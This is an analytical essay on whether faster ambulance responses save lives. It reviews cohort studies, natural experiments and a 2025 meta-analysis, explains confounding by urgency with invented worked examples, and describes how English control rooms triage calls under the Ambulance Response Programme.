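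The benefit of arriving within four minutes may come from cardiac arrests. The Denver researchers found it only in patients at intermediate or high risk of death, and their sample included people whose hearts had stopped. According to slides on the study from NASEMSO (2013), the association of US state emergency medical officials, medical patients who were not in arrest did not benefit. That leaves arrests and perhaps severe injuries to explain the effect.

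Blackwell and Kaufman had reported something similar in *Response time effectiveness* (2002), which the 2017 evaluation does not cite. They reviewed 5,424 urgent journeys to one trauma centre over six months, in a US county of 620,000 people, and 71 of the patients died. The death rate was 0.51% among patients who waited less than five minutes and 1.58% among those who waited longer, with roughly the same risk however far beyond five minutes the wait went. The percentages imply about seven deaths among some 1,370 patients reached within five minutes, compared with 22 if they had died at the slower group's rate. Blackwell and Kaufman described some of their cut-offs as arbitrary and warned that something other than time might explain the gap. But ambulances tend to reach the sickest people first, which makes speed look less beneficial than it is, so a raw difference in favour of speed deserves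 some attention.

Neither result supports an eight-minute target. If the benefit is real and general, it comes from arriving within four or five minutes, and England would need far more vehicles than it has ever had to reach half its callers that fast.

These studies have two limits that matter for England. First, they count only people whom an ambulance took to hospital, so they leave out those who died at home while waiting, the people a late ambulance harms most. Second, few of the patients waited long. *Implementing a nationwide criteria-based emergency medical dispatch system*, a Danish study, puts the median response in the Denver research at 5.8 minutes, with three quarters of patients reached within 7.7. Comparing six-minute waits with nine-minute waits is a fair test of the eight-minute target, but it gives very little idea of the effect of a 40-minute wait, and long waits were the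 main complaint of people who wanted the target gone.

### Injuries

Trauma surgeons have long taught that an injured person's chances are best in the "golden hour", the first 60 minutes after the injury. A group led by Newgard tested this idea using data on 3,656 injured adults whom 146 North American ambulance agencies took to 51 hospitals between 2005 and 2007, according to The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters. The evaluation of the English programme does not cite this study either, though this study is stronger than the Denver one on injuries. Crews had recorded an abnormal vital sign in every patient, and 22%, about 800 people, died, which gives a statistical model much more data than 71 deaths did.

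Sydney HEMS's *Scene time not linked to outcome in large cohort* (2010) reports no link between death and any part of the time before hospital. The odds ratio was 1.00 for the time to send a vehicle, the response, the time at the scene, the drive and the total. The upper confidence limit for the response was 1.04. If that is the ratio for one extra minute, as seems likely, the data are still consistent with five extra minutes raising the odds of death by 22%, which would take mortality from 22% to between 25% and 26%. The best estimate is therefore no effect, but a clinically important effect remains possible.

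The range of waits was again narrow, with a crew reaching half of these patients within 4.3 minutes and three quarters within 6.3. Two older studies from Quebec had linked longer total time before hospital with more deaths among the seriously injured, and some of the other research that found a link came from rural areas with long response times. Such waits are normal elsewhere in the world. *Association between prehospital time and outcome of trauma patients* covers 24,365 people in Japan, Korea, Malaysia and Taiwan. Their median response time was 20 minutes, and a quarter waited 39 minutes or more. Only 280 of them died within 30 days, so the researchers also recorded how well patients could function when they left hospital, which none of the American studies of response time did.

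"Trauma" covers injuries that delay affects very differently. A crew can stop a bleeding leg with a tourniquet in seconds, but it can do little for a torn spleen except drive to a surgeon, and a broken wrist can wait for hours. An average over all of these could be 1.00 even if minutes decided whether the patient with the bleeding leg survived. *Prehospital Trauma Scene and Transport Times for Pediatric and Adult Patients* also notes that some group within an average may still benefit from shorter times, and that researchers have hardly studied children. It adds that crews at a car crash may have to wait for firefighters to cut the patient out, so the recorded arrival can be much earlier than the first treatment.

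### Copenhagen and Norway

The largest study of unselected patients came out in 2024, well after the reform. Danish researchers linked 266,265 lights-and-sirens ambulance dispatches in the Capital Region around Copenhagen between 2014 and 2018 to the records of the 182,895 patients involved, and counted how many died within 30 days.

Danish patients whom ambulances reached sooner were more likely to die. Among those reached within 6.4 minutes, 9% died, and the share fell with each slower quarter of the sample, to 5.5% among those who waited more than 11.8 minutes. The pattern was the same for callers who reported chest pain, breathlessness or unconsciousness, but there was no significant pattern for traffic accidents. These raw percentages mostly reflect which patients dispatchers send ambulances to fastest. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses and the symptoms reported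 on the call, response time was not associated with death (odds ratio 1.00, 0.99 to 1.00).

Cardiac arrest was the exception, but even there mortality did not rise steadily with response time. It was 84.1% in the fastest quarter, 86.7% and 87.7% in the next two, and 85.5% in the slowest. Some people in the slowest quarter may have called about something else and collapsed late in the wait, but this is a guess.

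The Danish study's confidence interval is narrow enough that chance probably isn't hiding a large average effect. If its odds ratio is again for one extra minute, a ten-minute delay changes the odds of death by no more than about 5% on average, unless the adjustment failed to remove the effect of urgency (the next section discusses how likely that is). But a small group could still benefit a lot from speed. Suppose that in every 100,000 patients there are 1,000 for whom a five-minute delay raises the risk of death by ten percentage points. Delaying everybody by five minutes would kill 100 more people and raise overall mortality from about 7.15% to 7.25%. The odds ratio for each minute would then be 1.003, which rounds to 1.00, so the Danish study of 182,895 people could have reported the same result even if delay killed 100 in every 100,000 patients.

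In 2023 the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Ambulance response time and patients' outcome* reported similar raw results for every "code red" dispatch in Norway from 2017 to 2021. The chance of being alive after 30 days was lowest for patients whose ambulance arrived within 12 minutes. Patients with a stroke or a heart attack did worse than others however long they waited. The institute could not adjust for anything else about the patients, so its figures cannot separate the effect of a fast ambulance from the reasons for sending one fast, and they are not evidence for or against speed. Over the same years, emergency dispatches rose by 38% and the median response time rose from 10.6 to 11.7 minutes. Norway's parliament has settled on an expected standard of reaching nine patients in ten within 12 minutes in towns and 25 minutes in the countryside.

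### The 2025 review

Hansen, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) tried to bring all such research together in *Association of ambulance and helicopter response times with patient survival*. They screened 13,959 papers and kept 115 studies with 691,056 patients. More than a quarter of those patients come from a single study with exactly as many patients as the Copenhagen study. Three quarters of the studies concern cardiac arrest, 13 concern trauma, and only eight cover mixed or unspecified patients, who make up most of any ambulance service's work. Two of the 115 were randomised trials. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, which on their scale means the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate.

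Only 47 studies had tested whether response time and survival were linked, and the reviewers pooled 39 of them in five groups. The last column of the table gives I², an estimate of how much of the disagreement between studies comes from real differences between them or their methods rather than chance.

| Group | Studies | Patients | Pooled odds ratio | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drowning | 2 | 570 | 0.87 (0.68 to 1.13) | 69% |
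| Cardiac arrest after injury | 2 | 8,514 | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.02) | 16% |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | 235,736 | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.07) | 99% |
| Trauma | 5 | 22,400 | 1.21 (0.80 to 1.84) | 75% |
| Cardiac arrest | 27 | 140,757 | 1.02 (0.86 to 1.21) | 99.6% |

Every interval includes 1. Hansen and colleagues nevertheless write of a positive correlation in "selected, small populations", which their own table does not support.

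The cardiac arrest row averages 27 studies and shows no benefit from a faster ambulance, which is surprising because other figures link speed to survival. In the large Swedish study that *Spotlight on Research* describes, adjusted survival among patients with a shockable rhythm was 44% when the response took less than six minutes and 25% when it took between ten and fifteen. In the English, Canadian and Taiwanese research, each minute saved raised the odds of survival by between 22% and 24%.

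Some of the apparent disagreement between studies probably comes from how they report odds ratios. Some give the ratio for each minute and others for arriving within a limit such as eight minutes, and some measure the effect of a faster ambulance while others measure that of a slower one. In a study of 5,433 cardiac arrests in Bangkok, each extra minute multiplied the odds of leaving hospital alive by 0.94, and arriving within eight minutes multiplied them by 2.09. Both figures show a benefit from speed, although they lie on opposite sides of 1. The Denver group's two odds ratios for death are both below 1, but 0.81 in the study of injuries leans towards the slower ambulance and 0.70 in the later study favours the faster one. The Taiwanese result of 1.22 for each minute saved is equivalent to 0.82 for each minute lost. Pooling those two figures as if they came from separate studies would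 give an odds ratio of about 1.00, wrongly suggesting no effect, with very high heterogeneity.

Hansen and colleagues explain that they could not combine all the odds ratios in one analysis because some were for continuous times and some for thresholds, because the adjustments differed, and because some studies counted only survivors with good brain function. Within each group, they pooled the studies with "comparable" ratios. The article does not explain what made the ratios comparable, how the reviewers treated per-minute and threshold results, whether they converted all the ratios to the same direction, or which side of 1 favours a fast ambulance.

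The published interval of 0.86 to 1.21 suggests that the pooled odds ratios still mix different units or directions, though only the individual entries could settle it. When studies disagree this much, the usual method of pooling gives each of them nearly the same weight, whatever its size, so the odds ratios behind this interval must spread roughly from 0.4 to 2.6. If they were all ratios for one extra minute of waiting, nearly all should fall between about 0.75 and 1. For the average to reach 1.02, about as much weight must lie above 1 as below it, and it is hard to believe that half the research on cardiac arrest has found that patients do better when the ambulance takes longer.

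Differences between patients must also account for some of the spread. In CARES, the US register of cardiac arrests, survival falls steeply as response time lengthens when a bystander saw the collapse and the heart was in a shockable rhythm, but hardly changes when nobody saw it. People whose collapse nobody saw have often been dead for some time before anyone rings. A study restricted to witnessed arrests will therefore find a much larger effect than one with many unwitnessed arrests, even if both are sound. The two studies of arrest after injury both found 1.00, plausibly because hearts that stop from blood loss seldom respond to a defibrillator, so the crew has less to offer when it arrives.

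A pooled figure of 1.02 from such a collection therefore does not estimate the effect of a minute, and it gives no reason to doubt the studies that measured that effect. The review is more useful as a survey of the field, because it shows how few researchers have studied the ordinary emergency patient and how rarely they use the same measure. Hansen and colleagues concluded that nobody should act on the pooled results, which seems right. They also suggested that response time "may not be of major importance" for the vast majority of ambulance missions. That is hard to reconcile with their own statement, in the list of limitations, that the lack of data on those missions prevents general conclusions.

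A Danish project that includes the review may supply some of the missing work. Its leaders set out their plans in the abstracts of the *Oslo HEMS Conference 2023* (2023), a meeting on helicopter emergency medicine. They planned to follow the review with two studies of Danish dispatch records, one of them broken down by the type of problem the caller reports, and to finish in 2026. They also said they expected to find a lot of over-triage, so their definition of it deserves a close look.

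### How many callers are known to benefit

Cardiac arrest is the condition for which there is good evidence that single minutes save lives, and it accounted for 0.6% of the calls that Turner and colleagues counted. Choking belongs in the same group on physiological grounds and adds another 1,661 calls, or 0.2%. Control rooms cannot identify exactly these patients, so they must send the fastest response to more calls. Handlers initially logged 22,491 calls, 2.7% of the total, as Red 1, choking or drowning, yet nearly a third of the cardiac arrests were in other categories, including 21 among the 54,726 calls logged as minor medical problems.

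For the other 97% of calls, researchers have not shown a benefit from arriving a few minutes sooner, for reasons that vary by condition. A man with a sore back gains nothing medically from a fast ambulance. Delay does harm people having a heart attack or a stroke, but over half-hours rather than minutes. Minutes plausibly matter in a severe allergic reaction, a bad asthma attack or heavy bleeding, but nobody has measured the effect properly. Turner and colleagues list 4,400 calls about allergic reactions with no cardiac arrests among them. Most of those reactions may have been mild, or crews may have arrived in time with adrenaline, and the count is consistent with either explanation.

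Deaths are also a crude measure of what an ambulance does. Hansen and colleagues cite a trauma specialist who calls mortality an "insensitive outcome measure" for anything done before hospital, because so much happens to the patient afterwards. An elderly woman who lies on a cold floor for three hours with a broken hip will usually survive, and in nearly all of these studies she would count as unharmed by the delay.

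The clinicians who reviewed the English call categories for the programme wrote that most Red 2 patients "do not derive clinical benefit" from an ambulance within eight minutes. They were probably right, since the cohort studies found no benefit at that threshold. But their claim applies only to the difference between arriving in eight minutes and arriving in ten or twelve. Hardly anybody in the American cohorts waited 26 minutes, the average wait for Category 2 patients in England in March 2026, and no study here shows that such a wait is safe.

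## How far can the findings of no benefit be trusted?

Dispatchers send the nearest vehicle at top speed to the callers who sound closest to death. Those callers die more often than others even when the ambulance is quick, so a simple comparison of fast and slow responses will show more deaths among the fast ones. This is confounding by urgency, which Hansen and colleagues call by the more general term confounding by indication. They count it among the major limitations of research on response times, most of which is observational.

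### How speed can save lives and look deadly

Suppose an ambulance service takes 10,000 calls. A thousand callers are critically ill, and 30% of them die if the ambulance is fast and 40% if it is slow. Of the other 9,000, 1% die either way. The dispatchers get a fast ambulance to 800 of the critically ill. They also reach 1,800 of the others quickly, because those callers happen to live near a free vehicle.

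| Callers | Reached fast | Deaths | Reached slowly | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critically ill | 800 | 240 | 200 | 80 |
| Others | 1,800 | 18 | 7,200 | 72 |
| All | 2,600 | 258 (9.9%) | 7,400 | 152 (2.1%) |

In this example, fast ambulances prevented 80 deaths, because 240 of the 800 patients they reached died and 320 would have died with a slow ambulance. Yet the death rate among patients reached fast is nearly five times the rate among those reached slowly. The raw figures from Copenhagen and Norway also show a higher death rate among patients reached fast, but the difference is much smaller.

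### What adjustment can repair

Researchers can solve this problem if they know which callers were critically ill. They compare death rates for fast and slow ambulances within each group, then average the results, weighting them to reflect that one caller in ten is critically ill. This gives the correct death rates of 3.9% if everybody had a fast ambulance and 4.9% if nobody did.

Records seldom identify every critically ill caller. A call handler may code both a man with indigestion and a man whose heart is about to stop as "chest pain", even though the dispatcher can hear that the second man is struggling to speak. The next table repeats the calculation using records that identify only some of the critically ill callers and group the rest with everyone else.

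| Critically ill callers the records identify | Adjusted death rate, fast | Adjusted death rate, slow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Half | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Nine in ten | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| All | 3.9% | 4.9% |

In this invented example, a fast ambulance prevents a quarter of the deaths among critically ill patients, yet researchers whose records identified nine in ten of those patients would report that response time makes no difference. Other invented numbers would usually also produce a false "no difference", but at a different level of accuracy in the records. This is because, as the records improve, the estimate moves from fast responses appearing to increase deaths to appearing to prevent them, and so passes through zero.

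In the Copenhagen study, fast responses looked harmful until adjustment brought the odds ratio to 1.00. That result could mean that speed does nothing for the average patient, or that it helps a little and the adjustment removed most but not all of the confounding.

More elaborate statistics do not get around this. One common method, the propensity score, uses recorded facts to estimate how likely each patient was to get a given treatment, then compares patients with similar scores. *Outcomes after helicopter versus ground emergency medical services for major trauma* used this method and states that it cannot remove bias from things nobody measured. The problem is especially clear in *Prehospital transport prioritization and time-varying selection bias in traffic-related multi-patient incidents*, which covers 143,130 people in Japanese road accidents with at least two casualties. The first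 ambulance to leave the scene tends to carry the worst injured, so patients who leave first tend to do worse. The study modelled both the choice of patient and the outcome, to guard against a mistake in either model, but this method too can balance only the differences that crews wrote down.

Adjusting for severity of illness can also hide harm caused by delay. Crews usually measure how ill a patient is when they reach the bedside, after any harm from the wait has already occurred. If a man's blood pressure collapses during a twelve-minute wait and researchers compare him only with other people whose blood pressure collapsed, they remove part of the harm they are looking for. The Denver researchers adjusted for severity, and the North American trauma study included only patients with an abnormal vital sign, so both studies could have this problem.

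Unmeasured differences between patients can make delay look either more or less harmful than it is. People in remote places wait longer, and if they are also older or poorer, delay will look more harmful. Differences in urgency make it look less harmful, because dispatchers try to send ambulances faster to the most urgent patients. Urgency is probably the larger influence in most of these studies, but researchers cannot tell from the results how much bias remains.

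### Patients missing from the count

Most of the cohort studies include only people whom an ambulance brought to hospital. *Association of Time to Definitive Hemostasis With Mortality*, a study of patients with injuries to organs such as the liver, explains that patients who arrive after a long journey are likely to be more stable, because sicker patients have already died. Longer journeys would therefore be associated with fewer hospital deaths even if crews gave no treatment on the way.

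*Survival of the fastest?*, a Danish study, contains a good example of immortal time bias. Severely injured patients who went to a smaller hospital first and later transferred to a major trauma centre had worse injuries than those who went straight there, but survived more often. Patients had to survive the first hospital to be transferred, so everyone in the transferred group had already lived through the most dangerous hours. Their higher survival therefore doesn't show that the detour helped them.

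One way round the problem is to count the patients who are already dead when the crew arrives. *Does temporary location of ambulances (“fluid deployment”) affect response times* did this for a service that parked some ambulances at temporary posts. Those ambulances arrived two minutes sooner, and 1.5% of their patients were dead when the crew arrived, against 2.3% for the other ambulances. Nobody assigned the patients at random, the first comparison involved very unequal numbers of missions, and some of the dead had probably died before anyone called. Even so, a difference in deaths can arise before patients enter a hospital's records.

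### Small samples and small groups

A study that finds no difference may have had too few deaths to detect one. *Ambulance response times and mortality in elderly fallers* followed 503 people aged 65 and over, of whom 8%, or about 40, died. If half of them had a long wait and that raised their risk of death by half, from 6.4% to 9.6%, a study of this size would fail to detect such a large effect about three times in four.

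The difficulty is far worse when only a few patients benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting the small rise in the last section's example, from 7.15% to 7.25%, researchers would need about a million patients in each group, even without confounding. No study of ordinary ambulance calls in the 2025 review is nearly that large.

The usual remedy is to look separately at the people who might benefit. This works for cardiac arrest, which crews can identify with certainty, but it works badly for conditions such as internal bleeding, which doctors often confirm only in hospital. A researcher who selects patients by their hospital diagnosis again leaves out those who never reached hospital.

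### Harm that does not kill

Nearly all of this research measures deaths, but most 999 callers' lives are not in danger. A man with a dislocated shoulder benefits greatly from a paramedic with morphine. He suffers much more if he waits 90 minutes for her instead of ten, but survival statistics record the same outcome either way.

Falls are the clearest case of lasting harm. The research that the fallers study builds on found that older people who lie on the floor for a long time are much more likely to have serious injuries, to be admitted to hospital and to die. This link is also confounded, because people who cannot get up or reach a telephone are often frailer to begin with. But lying there directly causes pressure damage to skin and muscle, cold and dehydration, and a crew that arrives sooner limits all three.

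Delay may also affect death and disability differently. For this reason, the French analysis *Does Every Minute Really Count?* treats death and severe injury as separate outcomes. It also allows the value of a minute to change as the wait gets longer. In stroke, the main benefit of early treatment is that more survivors can walk and talk afterwards, which a count of deaths largely misses.

The PhOEBE programme, a research project led from Sheffield, looked for better measures of what ambulance services achieve. Its candidates included the change in a patient's pain score while the crew was there, survival after a serious emergency, and how often crews left someone at home who probably needed hospital. These are harder to record than response times. A control room computer logs the crew's arrival automatically, but a change in pain score can be measured only if a paramedic asks twice and writes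 both answers down, and survival only if someone links ambulance and hospital records. This partly explains why speed remained the headline figure for so long.

### Delays with an outside cause

A trial that delayed ambulances to randomly chosen callers would be the best way to avoid confounding by urgency, but no ethics committee would approve it. The next best method is a natural experiment, which uses delays caused by something unrelated to how ill the patient is.

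Wilde (2013), in *Do Emergency Medical System Response Times Matter for Health Outcomes?*, used distance. She took call records from Utah and measured how far each incident was from the headquarters of the nearest ambulance agency. People who live far away wait longer whether they have a sprained ankle or a failing heart. Economists call such an outside influence an instrument, and in its simplest form the calculation is a single division:

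effect of one minute = extra deaths among distant callers ÷ extra minutes they wait

If distant callers wait two minutes longer and die 0.4 percentage points more often, each extra minute adds 0.2 percentage points to the death rate. Wilde used a fuller statistical model built on the same idea. She found that longer response times significantly raised mortality and changed the likelihood of admission to hospital, but not what happened to patients once they were there. She argued that earlier medical researchers had found no effect because they ignored the link between severity and response speed.

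The division is valid only if distance affects death solely through the wait. Suppose that distant callers in the example are also poorer, and that poverty accounts for 0.3 of the 0.4 points. The true effect of a minute is then 0.05 points, a quarter of the estimate. *Re-examining the effect of door-to-balloon delay on STEMI outcomes*, a study of heart attack treatment, warns that distance from specialist care often goes with social and economic differences, which researchers usually need to adjust for. *A Matter of Life and Death?*, on the closure of Swedish emergency hospitals, adds that people may choose where to live partly according to their health. Wilde's distant patients probably also lived farther from a hospital, which would have given them a longer drive as well as a longer wait.

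Wilde's earlier version, *Do Response Times Matter?* (2008), found an effect on deaths but none on hospital use. The effect on deaths appears in both versions, but the hospital results depended on choices she made between the two. She also estimated that the benefits of faster responses would exceed their cost. The English researchers, who counted only cardiac arrests rather than everyone, concluded the opposite in 2011.

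Rain is another candidate, since it slows traffic. Lucchese (2020), in *It Could Be Worse...It Could Be Raining*, used rainfall at the time of each ambulance run to estimate that one more minute raised the patient's chance of dying by 0.7 percentage points and of a severe cardiovascular condition by 1.6 points. She put the total at 105 deaths a year, which implies about 15,000 patients a year.

The direction of Lucchese's result is more credible than its size, because 0.7 points a minute is hard to believe for ordinary patients. On the King County formula, survival from an untreated cardiac arrest falls by about 5.5 points a minute, so if arrests accounted for the whole effect, about one patient in eight would have to be in arrest. Among chest pain callers in south-west England, fewer than one in 300 were. Either Lucchese's patients were unusually ill or rain harms patients in other ways,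 for instance by slowing the drive to hospital, and the calculation attributes the effect of that delay to the response time.

### Marathons

Anupam Jena, a physician and economist at Harvard, and his colleagues used marathon road closures to study the effect of delays. Their patients were on Medicare, the public insurance that covers nearly all Americans over 65, and were admitted to hospital with a heart attack or cardiac arrest in 11 cities that hosted big marathons between 2002 and 2012. Of the 1,145 admitted on the day of a marathon, 28.2% died within 30 days, compared with 24.9% of the 11,074 admitted on the same day of the week in the five weeks before and after. The difference of 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.0) amounts to about 38 additional deaths.

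The researchers then tried to rule out other explanations. Hospitals admitted almost the same number of these patients on marathon days (10.6 per city against 10.5) and treated them in the same way. The gap persisted among patients with five or more chronic diseases, who were unlikely to have been running. Separate ambulance records showed that the drive from scene to hospital before noon took 4.4 minutes, or a third, longer than usual. There was no such delay in the evening, after the roads had reopened, or in areas away from the course. Jena told WBUR (2017), a Boston radio station, that the conclusion was "almost a diagnosis of exclusion".

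If the 4.4-minute delay explained all the extra deaths, each minute would have raised mortality by 0.75 percentage points. This is more plausible than a similar figure for a general population, because these patients had heart attacks or cardiac arrests and a quarter of them died even on normal days. But the delay was probably longer than 4.4 minutes for many of them. In *Running a Risk*, Wood quotes Jena as saying that 25% of the patients had driven themselves to hospital and had almost certainly lost more time than the ambulances did. If the delay was longer, each minute would have had a smaller effect on mortality.

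The study also measured the journey to hospital, which the English response time leaves out. It is evidence that short delays matter to heart patients at some point between the first symptom and arrival at hospital, but it cannot show whether a paramedic arriving sooner would have made up for a slow journey. This study, too, omits people who died before admission, so the true toll is probably larger.

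### Crews off sick

The largest natural experiment, and the only one here that covers ordinary English patients in large numbers, came out in August 2026. Sayli, Nicoletti and Moscelli, of the universities of York and Surrey, linked ambulance workforce records to hospital and death records for more than 11 million ambulance journeys to English emergency departments between 2013 and 2018. They compared patients at the same hospital who came from areas served by different ambulance stations, some of which had more staff off sick than others. According to the University of York's *NHS patients more likely to die when ambulance crews off sick* (2026), deaths within 24 hours of reaching hospital rose by 0.78% when unexpected sickness was higher than usual. Planned absence, such as annual leave, had no comparable effect. Older people, the most seriously ill and winter patients were worst affected.

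The universities' announcement does not give the starting death rate, but the 0.78% increase must be relative. If one patient in a hundred normally dies within a day of arrival, a relative rise of 0.78% means about eight more deaths per 100,000 journeys. A rise of 0.78 percentage points would nearly double the death rate, which is not a believable effect of a few paramedics being ill. If the increase is relative and half of the journeys took place when sickness was above its usual level, the total is about 430 extra deaths over the whole period.

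The announcement also leaves out how much extra sickness counted as "higher than usual", how much later the ambulances arrived, and the margin of error. The margin of error matters even with 11 million journeys. If the researchers had split the journeys into two halves, with a death rate of 1%, chance alone would produce a gap in deaths of 0.78% or more about one time in five. A higher death rate or a finer measure of sickness would make a gap that large less likely to arise by chance, and economists often report the effect of a typical rise in a quantity instead of comparing two halves. But the work is a discussion paper that has not yet been through a journal's review, and the headline figure is too small to accept without its confidence interval.

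Staff sickness may also harm patients in ways other than delay. A station that is short of staff has fewer ambulances on the road, so patients wait longer, but the remaining staff may also be tired, working with a partner they have never met, or less experienced than the person they are replacing. A Swedish study gives some reason to think that this matters. *The quality and efficiency of public and private firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) found that private ambulances did better than public ones on response time, which was in their contracts, but that their patients had a 1.4% higher risk of dying within three years. The researchers attributed this to cheaper, less qualified staff. The York and Surrey result therefore estimates the harm from being short of crews, and only part of that harm may come from arriving late.

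Three other problems could push the estimate either way:

- The winter virus that puts crews in bed also infects their patients. Comparing patients at the same hospital removes much of this, but not an outbreak in one town of several that share a hospital.
- A control room short of vehicles may send fewer people with minor problems to hospital. The patients who do arrive are then sicker on average, and the death rate rises without anyone extra dying.
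- Patients who die at home while waiting never reach an emergency department, so the study misses the worst results of a long delay.

The finding about annual leave fits the researchers' explanation but does not rule out the virus. Managers approve leave in advance, arrange cover and can refuse it in a busy week, so leave may well have no effect because shifts are still fully staffed.

### Do the two kinds of evidence conflict?

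The studies partly conflict. Wilde and Lucchese both report that minutes matter within the normal range of waits, while the cohort studies report that on average they do not. Most likely, speed has a small average effect, concentrated in a few patients. Confounding and small numbers probably hid this effect in the cohort studies, and the natural experiments probably exaggerate it because distance and rain affect patients in ways besides delaying the ambulance. The Copenhagen result would have to be badly biased to conceal a loss of 0.7 points a minute among callers in general, but it could easily conceal a loss a hundredth of that size.

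The evidence on long waits conflicts much less, because the cohort studies hardly observed any. It comes instead from shortages. Besides the sickness study, the economists Yuan and Clarke examined a government fund for moving patients out of English hospital beds in the winter of 2022–23. Delays in handing patients over to hospitals halved, the most critical patients got an ambulance 2.5 minutes sooner, and 30-day survival increased by 3.6%. These changes are measured from the level just before the money arrived, in the middle of a very bad winter, so some of the recovery would probably have happened without it. Still, response times and survival improved together when patients began to move through a blocked system.

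The findings of no benefit are strong enough to justify letting most Red 2 patients wait a few minutes past the old eight-minute limit, but not hour-long waits, which the studies were not designed to assess.

The two kinds of study also differ in whose outcomes they count. A cohort study follows the patient who got the ambulance but not the one who waited because it had gone. Moving a vehicle from one caller to another delays the first by roughly as much time as it saves the second, so it saves lives only if each minute of delay would harm the second more. When a station has three extra people on shift, it can reach some patients sooner without making others wait longer. The sickness study measures something close to the value of those three people, which a government needs to know when it decides how many paramedics to employ, but which is of little help to a dispatcher with one free ambulance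 and two callers.

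## How can a call handler find the most urgent calls before knowing what is wrong?

A dispatcher with one free ambulance and two callers needs to know who is in more danger, but the questions that would establish this take minutes. That delay is dangerous for a very small group of patients. According to the King County formula, in the type of cardiac arrest patients are most likely to survive, the chance of survival falls by about 22 percentage points over four minutes without treatment. Sending a vehicle to every caller immediately avoids the delay while vehicles are available, but only about six calls in a thousand are cardiac arrests, so nearly all the vehicles rushed out go to people who do not need such a fast response.

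The Ambulance Response Programme split the call into two stages. The handler first asks a few questions to identify patients who may be dying, and a dispatcher sends them help immediately. Everybody else gets a longer assessment, and the dispatcher waits up to a set time for the result, a practice called dispatch on disposition. The London and South Western services began this in February 2015, with a limit of 180 seconds instead of 60, and four more services joined in October.

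### The first half-minute

If the woman whose husband had chest pain had rung a control room that used the new method, the handler would first have asked whether he was conscious and breathing. If he was not breathing, or was unconscious and breathing noisily, the computer would have raised an alert and the dispatcher would have sent a vehicle straight away. Noisy breathing counts because people whose hearts have just stopped often gasp or snore for a while, and callers mistake this for a sign of life.

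Since he was awake and talking, the handler would next have said "tell me exactly what happened" and matched the answer to one of about sixty descriptors on the Nature of Call list. The dispatcher also sends a vehicle at once for choking or drowning, but not for chest pain. The handler would therefore have carried on with the ordinary questions, and the dispatcher would have sent an ambulance when the handler reached a disposition or the time limit expired, whichever came first.

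If the early questions miss a cardiac arrest, the ambulance service still sends a vehicle once a later answer reveals it, or at the latest when the time allowed for questions runs out. The patient loses the time in between, and chest compressions start later if the caller needed to be told to give them.

The early questions work only if the caller can answer them. A police officer ringing about a patient three streets away, for example, cannot say whether the patient is breathing. The questions also suited AMPDS less well than the other question system, because AMPDS already opens with similar ones. Services that used it risked asking them twice, and London did not add the early questions until January 2017.

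### Why four minutes

Turner and colleagues obtained data from three ambulance services on the time from the start of each call to its final code. The table gives the percentage of calls that handlers had finished assessing by each time.

| Seconds | South Western, Red 1 | South Western, Red 2 | Yorkshire, Red | London, Red | Yorkshire, Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 2.1 | 8.4 |
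| 120 | 65.8 | 31.9 | 57.2 | 42.2 | 48.7 |
| 180 | 86.3 | 55.8 | 83.6 | 76.9 | 80.5 |
| 240 | 93.8 | 71.6 | 93.0 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| 300 | 96.9 | 81.2 | 96.3 | 95.8 | 95.7 |

By the old limit of 60 seconds, London's handlers had finished assessing one Red call in fifty, so a dispatcher who sent a vehicle at that point was nearly always guessing. A longer limit also needed the early questions, because without them a third of the South Western's most urgent patients (the Red 1 column) would have waited more than two minutes before anybody knew how urgent they were.

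In the fourth minute, Yorkshire's handlers finished another 9% of Red calls and London's another 14%. In the fifth, they finished another 3% and 5%. The South Western trust tried a limit of 240 seconds from October 2015 and 300 seconds from December, then went back to 240 at the end of February. During the weeks at 300, the share of Red patients reached within 19 minutes fell, their median time to treatment rose by about five seconds a week, and the longest waits for Red 2 and Green patients grew. Turner and colleagues concluded that 180 seconds had brought most of the benefit, that 240 might add a little, and that going beyond 240 would add nothing.

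The experiment at 300 seconds provides limited evidence because it covered only one ambulance service for about twelve weeks in midwinter. The analysis adjusted for season, demand and hospital queues, but it had only one earlier winter for comparison.

The flattening curve also comes mostly from Yorkshire and London, which used AMPDS, a system that reaches its code fairly directly. NHS Pathways takes the handler through branching questions, and 28% of the South Western's Red 2 calls on that system were still unfinished at 240 seconds. A fifth minute would have completed a further 10%. Turner and colleagues argued that a four-minute cut-off protects the few patients whose serious illness is hidden in a long, complicated call, and that sending vehicles to such calls takes few resources if there are not many of them. That condition held in Yorkshire and London but not in the South West, and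 nobody counted how many of the slow calls turned out to be dangerous. Four minutes was a reasonable judgement based on better data than the sixty seconds it replaced, but the data did not identify it as the best cut-off.

In practice, many calls never reach the limit. After every service had adopted the method, the official clock for calls in Category 2, the new second tier, started after about two minutes on average, according to NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme Review* (2018). For Category 1, the new top tier, the clock starts after 30 seconds at the latest, and the average was 27 seconds. An average that close to the maximum means that the clock on most of these calls started at or just before the 30-second limit, so it is a poor guide to how quickly handlers recognised the problem.

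### What the questions catch

Four services using NHS Pathways reported how many cardiac arrests fell under each descriptor, three of them for October 2015 to March 2016 and one for the first three of those months. The questions on breathing and consciousness put 20,622 of the 845,350 calls in the top group. That group included 3,353 (68%) of the 4,913 patients who were in arrest or went on to have one. Only 16% of the people in the group had an arrest, so for each person who did, about five others were also sent an immediate vehicle.

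Not all five count as over-triage. Somebody who is unconscious and struggling for breath may be minutes from a cardiac arrest and needs a crew at the bedside. But ambulance staff complained in the programme's surveys that many of these calls were for drunk people. A drunk man snoring and a dying man gasping sound much alike over the telephone, and both fit "unconscious with noisy breathing", so a stricter question would exclude some patients of both kinds. Turner and colleagues doubted that over-triage could fall very far because the event is so rare.

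A capture rate of 68% is about what the full assessment used to achieve. In the year before London joined the trial, its handlers had put 64% of cardiac arrests in Red 1 by the end of their questions. London used the other question system, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the early questions find arrests nearly as well as the full assessment, and sooner.

Results varied widely among the four services. One put 79% of its cardiac arrests in the top group and another put 40% there, though both used the same questions and software. Differences in training probably explain some of this gap, since the handler has to listen to the patient's breathing and judge it.

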